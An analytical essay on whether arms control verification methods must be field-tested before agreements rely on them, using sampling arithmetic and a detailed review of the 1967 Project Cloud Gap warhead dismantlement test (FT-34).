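# Must verification methods be field-tested before arms control agreements rely on them?

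## The question, the two positions and what a test can prove

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and sometimes the work that leads to weapons. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping such an agreement. Governments do it with satellites, seismometers, radiation detectors, exchanged lists, seals, cameras and visiting inspectors. A method that looks sound on paper may still fail at a missile base in winter, and officials and scientists have disagreed since the late 1950s about whether methods must therefore be tested in the field first. Some say no government should rely on a method until people have tried it on real weapons, sites or machines. Others say that calculation, laboratory work and the study of representative samples (subsets from which one can draw conclusions about the whole) tell a government enough, and that trials add little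 for the money and can serve as a pretext for delay. The dispute began over nuclear explosions and warheads, and has since extended to missiles, chemical plants, biological facilities and now the data centres where companies train and run AI systems.

### From a declared list to a judgement

Most verification starts with a list in which each party declares how many of the limited items it has, of which types and where. Each party updates its list at agreed intervals, and the other party checks parts of it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the arms control version of this design to the negotiations of the 1980s. Under the resulting treaties, the parties tracked each missile or launcher from the time it entered the accounts until it was eliminated or converted. Inspectors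 visit declared bases at short notice and compare what they find with the list. They also watch missiles being destroyed, keep a permanent post at a factory gate, and under some treaties may ask to see a place where no limited items should be. Each state also uses its "national technical means", the treaty phrase for satellites, antennas and other sensors that it operates itself.

Collecting evidence is the easier part of verification. *Verification*, from a mid-1980s book published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the work into stages. People gather data, process it into a usable form, analyse it, decide whether the event looks like a violation, and weigh how much a violation would matter. A government then chooses its response, which may be to do nothing. Professional judgement and politics matter more at each successive stage. People can also find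 a violation where there is none, and designers can reduce these false alarms only by making some stage less sensitive to real violations.

### Kinds of evidence about a method

A field test is a trial of a verification method on real objects or sites, under working conditions. The method might be a radiation detector meant to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. People often use "test" for much more limited trials, and much of the dispute is about what those trials leave open.

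| Kind of evidence | What people do with the detector | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis | Calculate from theory, records and laboratory data which neutrons and gamma rays should come through the casing | Whether the device and its operators perform as calculated |
| Laboratory test | Measure a known piece of plutonium on a bench | How the other parts of a weapon, and the site, affect the reading |
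| Test on surrogates | Measure a harmless or unclassified object that stands in for the warhead | Whether the stand-in resembles the warhead in the respects that matter |
| Field test with a cooperative host | Measure real warheads in a working depot, under its safety and security rules | What happens when the host wants the method to fail |
| Field test with a red team | Do the same while people with orders to cheat present a false object or hide a real one | Which tricks the red team did not think of, or had no permission to try |

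Mayhew and colleagues describe two problems that show why the middle rows of the table differ. First, the materials around the plutonium in an intact warhead weaken and distort its radiation, which may let a host pass off another radioactive source as a weapon. A laboratory can study this if it has good enough surrogates. Second, the host will probably insist on formal certification of any sensor before it comes near a warhead, and nobody will know how long that takes, or how it affects the instrument, until someone tries to bring one into a depot. After decades of research, no treaty has yet used a system of this kind.

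Some field tests are demonstrations, held mainly to convince another party or a legislature that a method works, and their organisers may have few doubts of their own. Years of ordinary use can also take the place of a trial. According to a declassified study by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US intelligence satellites, officials judged the verification measures for the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 and 1974 adequate largely from experience in the late 1960s. They were relying on working systems with a record, so the absence of a special trial before those agreements is weak evidence of whether a wholly new method could do without one.

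### Before signature, ratification or implementation

A state relies on a verification method when it signs, ratifies or acts on an agreement because it trusts the method. "Test before you rely" therefore has at least three meanings, with very different requirements.

A test before signature can still shape the treaty's text. Negotiators who know how long it takes to measure a missile can write that time into the inspection rules, rather than guess and later need the other side's consent to correct a mistake. Between signature and ratification, the wording is mostly fixed. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so a trial at this stage tends to be a demonstration for senators. After ratification, inspectors can rehearse at their own side's bases before they visit the other side's, and can fix procedures if the treaty allows it. But if they discover then that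 the method cannot work at all, their country is already bound by the treaty.

A legislature that wants verification methods tested in practice before it ratifies a treaty may be asking for something that only ratification allows, unless the parties agree on a separate trial. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, and its companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions contained new arrangements for exchanging geological and seismic data and for placing observers at explosions. As SIPRI pointed out, these arrangements could not begin before ratification, so they were still untried a decade later, although experience with them would have helped anyone judging a complete test ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a milder form of the same problem. Much of its worldwide monitoring network operates today, but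 Mayhew and colleagues note that its on-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

### The case for testing first

The dispute over whether verification or disarmament should come first goes back to 1946. In June of that year Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for international control of atomic energy, under which a working control system had to exist before the United States gave up its weapons. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed for the Soviet Union that the weapons be banned first and the means of checking established afterward. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* follows the argument into the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, where the Soviet ambassador Tsarapkin complained that the Americans wanted to discuss how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. In SIPRI's reconstruction, the Americans answered that you should make sure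 there is some way of preserving the skin before you shoot the bear. The Soviet side could reply that debate over how good verification must be has no natural end, and that two states that already have an agreement both have good reason to preserve it.

Those who want tests take the American side and add that methods can fail in ways desk analysis misses. A verification method consists of an instrument, the people who use it and the place where they use it. Desk analysis is good mainly for assessing the instrument, because people's performance is harder to predict. President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962. His adviser McGeorge Bundy said the photo-interpreters' conviction persuaded him, since the pictures meant little to a layman. Two decades later, US officials showed journalists infra-red films that they said recorded arms shipments to El Salvador.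 One reporter could make out only fuzzy white shapes and relied on the voice-over for the rest. SIPRI used both stories to make a point about trust in experts, but they apply equally to testing, because a bench test of the camera would not have tested how people interpreted its images.

Evasion, a deliberate attempt by the inspected party to keep the method from detecting a violation, is another reason to test methods, and it is also why a friendly trial may mislead. Amrom Katz, an American sceptic of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), argued that US intelligence had counted Soviet missiles so well because the Soviet Union did not make the job impossible. On that view, success with a tolerant host is little evidence of how a method would perform against a host who hides things. Taken too far, the argument makes every success a ground for suspicion, but it is a good reason to give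 a red team real freedom to cheat.

The last argument for field-testing is that experts from two countries who have seen the same readings on the same instrument have less to dispute afterwards. A joint trial also shows each side what the other will have to put up with. SIPRI gives a reason for caution, citing a psychological experiment in which students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When asked afterwards which worker needed closer watching, the supervisors nearly always chose the one they had already been watching, apparently because they suspected that he had worked only under observation. Watching somebody comply does not always increase trust in him, and this probably applies to trials between rival states too.

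### The case for analysis

Trials on real weapons take money, staff and time at military sites that have other work to do. Verification in general faces the same constraints. According to Mayhew and colleagues, cost was the main reason the United States and Russia let the 1991 START I treaty lapse in 2009 and negotiated New START, which had lighter procedures. A government that finds routine inspections too expensive will be reluctant to pay for trials of inspections that may never happen.

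Secrets are a larger obstacle for some methods. A field test that uses a real warhead instead of a surrogate exposes the warhead to instruments and, if the test is joint, to foreigners. The country that demands inspection may dislike being inspected too. When a US senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defence plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. A trial also reveals how well the method works. SIPRI held that some uncertainty about the other side's monitoring abilities helps to deter cheating, which would be an argument against well-publicised tests. But it also quoted Paul Warnke, the chief US negotiator of the second SALT treaty, who suspected that US monitoring was better than Moscow believed and that the Soviets would worry more about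 getting caught if they knew a little more about it.

Another argument is that the results of field tests are predictable. If physicists know the strength of a source and the thickness of its shielding, they can calculate what a detector will register, and a trial confirms what everybody expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which objected to the 1967 warhead dismantlement test, belongs on this side. So does the closing chapter of the SIPRI book, which concluded from the state of the technology that a complete nuclear test ban, a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons and a freeze on deploying land-based missiles could all go ahead at once if verification were the only concern. The chapter was more cautious about chemical weapons, where the parties still had to agree on a role for on-site inspectors. This caution was sensible, because inspectors in chemical plants lacked the long record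 that satellites and seismometers had by then.

Delaying an agreement for a trial leaves the weapons in place, and some people want that delay. President Nixon told his SALT negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, thought Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept. The Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, but an analysis quoted by SIPRI found that many of the officials concerned opposed any such ban on principle. A demand for more tests can also be a way to block an agreement, as critics alleged in the 1980s dispute over measuring the yield of nuclear explosions. Such motives do not settle whether a technical doubt is sound, but they are a reason to ask a government that wants another test what result would satisfy it.

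### How much doubt is acceptable

No method finds every violation, so verification is considered adequate when a government is willing to accept the doubt that remains. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* records the best-known American formulation, which Paul Nitze gave the Senate during its hearings on the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). Nitze said that if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated this standard and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

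The addition lowers the size of the violation that inspectors have to find, and so increases the amount of inspection needed. Baker could not have determined by experiment whether to make it. Mayhew and colleagues say that "sufficient confidence", their name for much the same thing, is a political standard that depends on the relationship between the parties, their record and the consequences of a violation. They add that the standard should tighten as arsenals shrink. Ten per cent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than ten per cent of 100, and in a world with no declared warheads, one or two hidden ones could matter a great deal.

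SALT shows that the political part can change greatly while the evidence stays the same. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all gave the agreements excellent reports on compliance, and the Reagan administration, as SIPRI observed, rejected them on the basis of the same evidence. The official term also changed, from "adequate" to "effective" verification. SIPRI thought this was little more than semantics, but the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* treats it as a stricter standard that emphasizes on-site inspection. If Heritage is right, the change mattered for testing, because it shifted reliance from satellites that had flown for years to inspection procedures that hardly anyone had tried.

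### What sampling theory supplies and what it leaves out

Inspectors can seldom look at everything, so they look at a sample, and the mathematics of sampling is the strongest part of the case for analysis. Suppose that a share *f* of the items on a list violates the agreement. Inspectors pick *k* items at random, and when they have a violating item in front of them they recognise it with probability *d*. Each pick then exposes a violation with probability *fd* and fails to do so with probability 1 − *fd*. All *k* picks fail with probability (1 − *fd*)^*k*. The detection probability, which is the chance that the method reveals a violation of a stated size, is therefore about

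1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*

The formula is approximate. Because inspectors do not draw the same item twice, the true figure is slightly higher when the sample is a large part of the list. The results below are for a list in which one item in a hundred violates.

| Chance of recognising a violation (*d*) | Detection probability with 300 items sampled | Items needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 |
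| 0.5 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2,995 |

The political standard determines the share *f*. A government that worries only about violations in a tenth of the items needs a sample of 29 for the same 95 per cent, if *d* is 1. The sample size *k* depends on the budget and on what the other side will allow. Sampling theory cannot supply *d*, which depends on the instrument, the light, how tired the inspectors are and how good the fake is. SIPRI gives a hypothetical case under the second SALT treaty, which forbade certain changes of more than 5 per cent in a missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry). It suggests that existing techniques might establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. An analyst who assumed *d* = 1 for such a missile would badly overstate how well the method works, and the result would look just as precise as a correct one.

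The formula also assumes that each check is an independent chance of detection, an assumption an evader will try to undermine. Suppose a trick has an even chance of defeating the detector. If it works on some items and fails on others at random, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of detecting the violation. If it works on either every item or none, the chance is half of 95 per cent, or about 48 per cent, and a larger sample can't raise it above 50. Finding out which case applies requires trying the trick on the actual equipment.

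The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A method that wrongly flags one lawful item in a hundred has a 95 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300 checks of a party that has done nothing wrong. A field test therefore needs to measure how often the method raises false alarms as well as how often it detects violations.

Even with a perfect count, observers can disagree about whether a state is complying. SIPRI describes a scheme in which a state moves a limited number of missile launchers among many shelters and opens some of the shelters, chosen at random, to the other side's satellites. Suppose there are 1,000 shelters and 100 permitted launchers, and 50 shelters are opened. The observers should see about five launchers. If the state has secretly built 20 more, they should see about six. A count of five or six is consistent with both compliance and cheating, and observers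 will tend to interpret it as they expected to.

None of this helps to find an item that is missing from the list. The INF Treaty obliged the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles, and it destroyed the 239 that it had declared. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was disposing of its own SS-23s, which Washington had not known existed. Hafemeister reports that 72 in all had gone undeclared in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, and the United States settled on a finding of "probable" violation. Had all 311 missiles been on one list open to inspection, a random sample of a dozen would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including one of the 72. Because the 72 were not listed, inspecting all 239 declared missiles would not have found any of them. For this reason, specialists distinguish between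 the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. A field test at a declared site, however realistic, measures only correctness. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, learned this in 1991, when Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light after the agency had spent years looking mainly at declared material in declared places.

### What a run of successes proves

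A method that completes *n* attempts without failing may still have a failure rate above zero. One that fails one time in fifty, for example, will often get through twenty attempts without failing. Statisticians therefore ask how high the true rate could be before a run with no failures became implausible. If the method fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this result, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

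Sixty trials of a detector without a miss thus put an upper bound of about 5 per cent on its miss rate, and lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes 300 trials. The 5 per cent bound is often good enough for sampling. If *d* is 0.95, the lowest plausible value after sixty such trials, the 300-item inspection above still has a 94 per cent probability of detection. A modest field test can therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty about *d*, the one number that theory does not supply.

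The bound is easy to misuse, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95 per cent upper limit, adopted out of caution, may backfire when used in further decision calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the whole range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. If a procedure has five steps, each with a clean record and an upper bound of 5 per cent on its failure rate, combining the bounds gives a 23 per cent chance that at least one step fails. But the five true rates are most unlikely to all sit at their upper limits. Someone who wants to reject a method can use this calculation to produce an alarming figure even when no failures have been observed.

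A worse difficulty for arms control is that the rule assumes the next attempt resembles the earlier ones. An inspected state, unlike a surgical patient, may study the inspector's technique and find ways to counter it. During the 1970s the United States intercepted the telemetry of Soviet missile tests, the radio signals that report how a missile is performing in flight. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* recounts that the Soviet Union learned through espionage in the middle of the decade how capable this monitoring was, and began to encrypt the signals, probably partly for that reason. Such encryption was simple to add and could defeat the most powerful computers. However many interceptions had succeeded before then, dividing three by their number gave no information about the failure rate afterwards.

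Trials with a red team only partly close this gap. Sixty clean trials spread evenly over three tricks are twenty trials of each, which leaves an upper bound of roughly 15 per cent on each trick's success rate and no bound on a fourth trick. Red-team trials are mostly useful for the deceptions that succeed or nearly succeed, since one success proves that a weakness exists, while no series of passes can prove that there are none.

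### When a trial is worth its cost

In decision theory, a trial is worth holding if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the gain from the better decision, exceeds the cost of the trial plus the cost of the delay. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and delays an agreement by a year, which the government values as a $30 million loss. If relying on a bad method or rejecting a good one would be a $1 billion mistake, the trial is worth holding only if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of changing what the government does.

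Nobody will know these figures accurately, and it is strange to put a price on a treaty, but the first term is useful and can often be estimated. Suppose a government will accept an agreement if inspectors who sample 300 items have a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation present in 1 per cent of the items. By the sampling formula, it needs *d* to be at least about 0.76. If analysts who otherwise disagree all put *d* between 0.85 and 0.95, or all put it below 0.5, a trial is very unlikely to change the decision. If their estimates run from 0.4 to 0.9, the result could fall on either side of the threshold, and the trial is probably worth its cost. "Changing the decision" includes redesigning the method or asking for a different inspection clause, which are more likely than abandoning a treaty. It also includes changing somebody else's decision, so a demonstration that teaches its organisers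 nothing can still meet this criterion if it sways the other party or a doubtful senator.

When deciding whether a trial is worth the delay, two honest governments may differ most over how much harm the delay would do, because that depends on how much they want the agreement. A government that does not want it at all will see no harm in delay, or will count it as a gain, so by the same reasoning it will favor almost any proposed trial.

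## The 1967 field test of nuclear weapon dismantlement

In April 1963 the US delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks suggested that the United States would transfer 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would transfer 40,000 kg. Soviet diplomats objected that such offers were not disarmament. In September 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, therefore added that both countries would obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons and would demonstrate the destruction to each other. The uranium would then come under international safeguards, along with an agreed amount of plutonium from the same weapons. This history comes from *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report on the field test that resulted from Goldberg's offer.

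The offer had two conflicting requirements: foreign inspectors had to be sure that the objects they saw were real weapons, but they could not learn how the weapons worked. In 1965 ACDA and the Defense Department gave the problem to Project Cloud Gap, a joint programme they had started two years earlier. According to *Project CLOUD GAP*, a collection of declassified records on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the programme's purpose was to find out whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible.

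ACDA also asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose plants built and dismantled American nuclear weapons, for two desk studies. One was to estimate how much secret weapon information the procedure might reveal, and the other was to design a building for the work. The AEC delivered them in January and March 1966. ACDA and the Defense Department therefore had both studies when they approved the plan for Field Test 34 (FT-34) that August, which makes FT-34 a good case for asking what a field test adds to desk analysis.

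Under the planned procedure, each country would set up a single plant to dismantle weapons. Inspectors would walk through the empty building, then look at a batch of weapons in their outer cases, count them and perhaps weigh them. They would wait outside the fence while the host's workers took the weapons apart. Afterwards they would tour the building again, watch the explosives burn, follow the disposal of the scrap and measure samples of the recovered uranium and plutonium. They would never see inside a weapon, so they would have to infer that the weapons were real from what entered and left the plant.

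### Forty real weapons and thirty-two fakes

No single American plant did all of this work, so the organisers used four. Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart, Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky dealt with the non-nuclear parts. Field operations ran from 21 June to 20 October 1967. The whole test took about 43 man-years, 23 of them from staff on loan from the Defense Department.

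The AEC supplied forty real weapons of five types, all due for retirement. The organisers made 32 fakes from training weapons and conventional munitions, then divided all 72 items into four identical batches of ten real weapons and eight fakes. The 26 inspectors were military officers, all but one on active duty, with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days of training for the test. They worked in teams of two and four so that the organisers could compare team sizes, and on the whole the bigger teams did not do much better.

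Because the organisers had planted fakes and knew which objects they were, they could count both the fakes that inspectors accepted and the genuine objects that they called fake. If every object had been genuine, an inspector who called each one real without looking would have scored 100 per cent. Under the rules, inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it.

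Different teams had different levels of access to the weapons, and each level included everything allowed at the one below.

| Access level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Correct calls in the field | ACDA's combined average | Classified items exposed, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look at the outside, measure it and note the weight | 48% | 53% | 34 |
| 2 | Look through access doors and use a Geiger counter | 68% | 67% | 41 |
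| 3 | Take photographs and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 75% | 71% | 60 |
| 4 | Study X-ray pictures | 80% | 80% | 112 |
| 5 | Watch and measure the whole disassembly | Not tried | 100% | Not tried |

The combined averages mix results from two exercises. After the field work, five three-man teams from AEC laboratories judged the same weapons and fakes from booklets of data, and ACDA averaged their scores with those of the field inspectors. The 100 per cent figure at level 5 comes from the laboratory teams alone. Even with complete information, some of their members were only 99 per cent convinced that the real weapons would explode with full force, because in some designs a flaw too small for an inspector to notice could reduce the yield considerably.

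### How the inspectors did against the forecast

The planners designed the fakes so that inspectors with more access would recognise more of them. They expected one of the four types to fail at level 2, a second at level 3 and a third at level 4, while the last would pass at every level used in the field test. Numerical forecasts like this are rare in verification research, and this one makes it possible to check how much the planners already knew.

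| Access level | Fakes recognised: forecast | In the field | On paper | Real weapons recognised: forecast | In the field | On paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 8% | 100% | 85% | 98% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 23% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 53% | 23% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 62% | 58% | 100% | 95% | 96% |

The planners forecast the results for the fakes well, getting the direction right and never missing by more than 15 percentage points. For a batch of ten real weapons and eight fakes, their figures imply overall scores of 56, 67, 78 and 89 per cent, and the inspectors scored 48, 68, 75 and 80. Even without the test, the forecast would have given a fair idea of how recognition depended on access.

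They had wrongly assumed that there would be no false alarms. At level 1, the inspectors rejected 15 per cent of the real weapons but only 3 per cent of the fakes. Their judgments were correct 48 per cent of the time, whereas calling every item real would have been correct 56 per cent of the time. ACDA attributed the false alarms to guessing by some inspectors. False alarms could seriously damage a treaty. If inspectors checked real weapons in batches of ten, and each weapon had an independent 15 per cent chance of rejection, an honest host would face at least one false accusation in about 80 per cent of batches.

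The paper teams hardly ever rejected a real weapon, so ACDA would have missed most of the problem if it had run only the paper exercise. They may have made this mistake less often than the inspectors partly because they were specialists from weapon laboratories, while the inspectors were officers with ten days' training. But a real inspectorate would also have to recruit and train people.

The score on fakes probably overstates how well inspectors would detect cheating, even at level 4. It is an average over four types of fake, in a mix chosen by the planners. If they had included only the type they expected to fool everybody, the forecast at level 4 would have been 0 per cent instead of 75. A host that wanted to cheat would use the best fake it could make every time. The 62 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of *d*, the chance of recognising a violation, against a serious opponent.

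Fakes also made up 44 per cent of each batch. This gave the organisers plenty of data from few weapons, but it may have made the inspectors more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary treaty partner. It also raised the share of their accusations that were correct. At level 4 that share was about nine in ten. With the same error rates and one fake in every hundred weapons, it would be about one in nine.

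### Secrets on the shop floor

Classification specialists from the AEC attended every inspection and listed the secrets it exposed. Of the 34 items at the lowest level of access, only two came from inspecting the weapons at Pantex, while 21 came from tours of the buildings, which inspectors made to check that nobody had hidden nuclear material in the plant beforehand. The tools and fixtures there had been made for particular weapons, so inspectors who measured or sketched them learned something about those weapons' dimensions.

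Inspectors also examined empty containers for the nuclear cores of weapons. The containers counted as unclassified when no weapon was with them, but inspectors correctly deduced the dimensions of the cores and another classified design feature from them. One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material from a work area that staff had cleaned to the normal standard, and laboratory analysis of the sample revealed another secret. On one weapon, the length of an external antenna was enough to work out the frequency of the radar that set off the fuze.

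The increase from 60 secrets to 112 at level 4 came entirely from the X-ray pictures. Repeat counting exaggerates this increase, because ACDA counted a secret again whenever inspectors could learn it by a second route. Without the repeats, the lowest level exposed 33 secrets and the highest 60. The secrets also differed in importance. ACDA asked a group of anonymous experts to rate what the information at each level would be worth to a foreign country, and their average rating rose from 9 at level 1 to 97 at level 4. The average for complete access was 445, because some experts gave extremely high scores to a full weapon design.

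Inspectors noticed only 56 per cent of the secrets exposed to them. This offers a host country little reassurance, because the inspectors were officers on temporary duty, and a foreign government could instead send weapon designers, who might notice more.

ACDA estimated that a special plant with general-purpose tools, masked weapon surfaces and well-mixed debris would reduce the number of classified items exposed at the lowest access level from 34 to one. At the highest level, 59 would still be exposed, because changes to the building would not affect what the X-ray pictures showed. These are untested estimates, although they are based on a list compiled in the field. ACDA added that even the unclassified outside of a weapon might be of considerable interest to foreign observers.

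### Measuring what came out

At the end of the process, the inspectors had to check the host's claims about the purity of the uranium and plutonium and the enrichment of the uranium. They did this in the host's laboratories, either by watching technicians or by doing the analysis themselves where safety rules allowed. Plant staff falsified some sample results. In all, the staff attempted 187 such evasions, and the inspectors caught seven, or 4 per cent.

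Most of the seven detections were accidental. In a special exercise on uranium, one team caught three evasions only because altered equipment had malfunctioned, and another caught one because a technician said too much to his supervisor in front of the inspectors. Neither skill nor direct involvement in the analysis helped noticeably. ACDA finally brought in three professional scientists from the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, and they caught none of the twelve evasions they faced. With so few evasions, a true detection rate of up to about 22 per cent could plausibly produce the same result, but the result suggests that better analysts would not have solved the problem.

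If *d* is 0.04, inspectors who test 300 samples, of which 1 per cent are false, have about an 11 per cent chance of finding any violation, instead of the 95 per cent that perfect recognition would give them. To reach 95 per cent, they would need about 7,500 samples. The average sample in the main exercise took 164 minutes, so testing that many would take more than 20,000 hours in the laboratory.

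ACDA nevertheless called the 4 per cent a substantial risk for the evader. That is defensible if the host cheats on a large scale. Testing 150 samples, half of them false, would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection, and a host that wants to exaggerate a stock of many tonnes may have to falsify many samples. But this assumes that the host keeps making mistakes at the same rate. During the test, the staff repaired the faulty equipment and warned the technicians to be more careful, and they became more successful over the weeks. A government could practise for years before the first foreign inspector arrived.

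The falsified uranium results made the content of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, look about 2 per cent higher than it was. Specialists who reviewed the exercise thought that a host in control of the laboratory could overstate it by about 5 per cent without being detected. For the Soviet Union's 40,000 kg, the shortfall would be nearly 2,000 kg. The original concept had required only that inspectors have access to the assay laboratory. After the test, ACDA recommended that they control it completely or send the samples home.

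The weighing also went badly. Inspectors tried to compare the weight of each batch of weapons with the weight of everything that came out, to show that the host had kept nothing back. Their worst discrepancy was 800 pounds (about 360 kg), which was only 3 per cent of the weight of an average batch but about 93 per cent of the weight of its fissile material. A host could therefore have kept almost all the fissile material from a batch without causing a discrepancy larger than the inspectors' own error.

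The individual results suggest that the imbalances had more than one cause. On the second batch, three teams came within 12 pounds of a perfect balance, while the fourth was 800 pounds out, which looks like a mistake by that team. In the other group of inspectors, every team was between 253 and 477 pounds out on both of its batches, so the scales or the process probably caused those errors. The scales at Pantex were unreliable and could not weigh the largest bombs. The smelter lost an unknown amount up its chimney. Inspectors also made errors copying figures and converting kilograms to pounds. ACDA concluded that the host should weigh the fissile material separately, on sensitive scales.

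### Whether the test was worth holding

Before the test, the AEC's staff told ACDA and the Defense Department that they doubted its value. They cooperated anyway, and the classification division alone put in about 28 man-months. On 21 November 1967, a month after the last inspection, Allan Labowitz, the AEC's special assistant for disarmament, explained the staff's position to the commissioners in a memo, *Project Cloud Gap* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1967). The staff had expected "few, if any, unanticipated results". They also relied on a judgement within the US government that it would not matter whether the parties destroyed real weapons, as long as they handed over the agreed amounts of material. Labowitz reported that nothing in the test had given the staff reason to change their minds.

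ACDA drew the opposite lesson in January 1969, saying the test had shown that "all problems cannot be anticipated". It recommended another test before the United States agreed to let foreigners inspect the destruction of its weapons. It wanted American inspectors to carry out this second test in the actual facilities, with the planned procedures and the specific types of weapon to be destroyed.

Both organisations had an interest in the answer. The AEC owned the plants and guarded the secrets, and the ACDA office that wrote the final report existed to run field tests. Looking at what each claim gets right is more useful than weighing those interests.

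The AEC's first argument holds up well on the main question. Everybody expected more access to increase both certainty and leaks, and it did. The planners' forecast of how many fakes inspectors would recognise was close enough for most purposes. The remedy both sides favoured afterwards, a single special plant with very little access to the weapons, was already part of the concept before the test. Labowitz wrote that the test had strengthened the staff's conviction that such a plant was vital. That is compatible with his view that the test had little value, because more confidence in an existing plan does not change the decision.

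The argument is weaker on the details. The planners had forecast no false alarms. They also cannot have planned for weights that were wrong by almost the whole nuclear content of a batch, since the inspectors were relying on the weights to show that nothing was missing. Whoever treated the empty containers as unclassified presumably did not expect a visitor to deduce secrets from them. Some of these discoveries led to changes in the recommended procedure. If the United States had learned about the containers and the dust during a real inspection, Soviet officers would have had the information too, and the United States could not have taken it back.

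A smaller trial could have made several of the same discoveries. A few classification specialists walking through the plants and looking for what would interest a Soviet inspector might have found most of the leaks, and a week of weighing would have revealed the problems with the scales. ACDA admitted that one study group could have gathered the plutonium data without the expense of sending eight teams through Rocky Flats. Measuring the false alarm and evasion rates did require people, fakes and repeated judgements, although staff had designed the evasions to be undetectable, so it was predictable that most would succeed.

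The AEC's second argument is stronger than it first sounds, because the uranium offer went with a proposal to stop producing fissile material for weapons. If both countries stop production and each gives up a fixed amount of its stock, each has that much less for bombs, whether the material came from warheads or from storage. A country that puts uranium in a fake warhead and has it destroyed in front of inspectors still loses the uranium. On this view, inspectors didn't need to know whether the warheads were real, so the X-rays and radiation detectors exposed secrets unnecessarily.

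But Goldberg had added the destruction of weapons for a political reason. The Soviet Union had said that a transfer of material was not disarmament, and a country with a large reserve of uranium could hand over the reserve and keep every warhead. If Soviet inspectors saw objects that might well be dummies, the Soviet Union would raise the same objection again. The AEC's staff were right about the material balance, but their argument did not address Goldberg's political purpose.

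Their argument also depends entirely on measuring the material. If the agreed amount of uranium is what matters, the most important result of FT-34 is that 180 of the 187 falsifications by the host's staff went undetected. Labowitz discussed the recognition of weapons and the leaks, but not the laboratory results. He could have replied that uranium, unlike a dismantled weapon, is still there afterwards, so an international agency could measure it again in its own laboratory. That is a good reply, and it amounts to the change that ACDA recommended after the test.

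ACDA's case for a second test is sound within limits. Many of the surprises in FT-34 were specific to particular sites, involving the fixtures at Pantex and Oak Ridge, a smelter, and a set of scales. A new plant would remove some of these problems and introduce others, so there was good reason to rehearse in the building the inspectors would visit. There was much less reason to test again whether inspectors could recognize fake weapons from the outside, since FT-34 had already found that they could hardly do it. The point that people cannot anticipate every problem supports a rehearsal before the first foreign inspection, where a mistake would be irreversible. But it remains true after any number of tests, so it gives a government no basis for deciding when to stop testing.

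By the end, ACDA and the AEC wanted nearly the same procedure. ACDA accepted that protecting most secrets meant restricting inspectors to the outside of the weapons, where they had recognised 3 per cent of the fakes. It said that inspectors would then have very little confidence that the weapons were real, and that reasonable certainty would require complete access. Labowitz thought that positive identification was impossible without exploding the devices. A government that refused both complete access and explosions had to rely on the uranium. The AEC's staff had started from that position, but they had not asked for a laboratory under the inspectors' control.

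### How Cloud Gap ended

The test did not affect any treaty because the two countries never agreed on the transfer. In *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, Aftergood (2005) called FT-34 "a road not taken" and scarcely a footnote in the history of nuclear weapons, although the organisers left more than a thousand pages of records. He still thought there was something to learn from a government that tested its policy options empirically.

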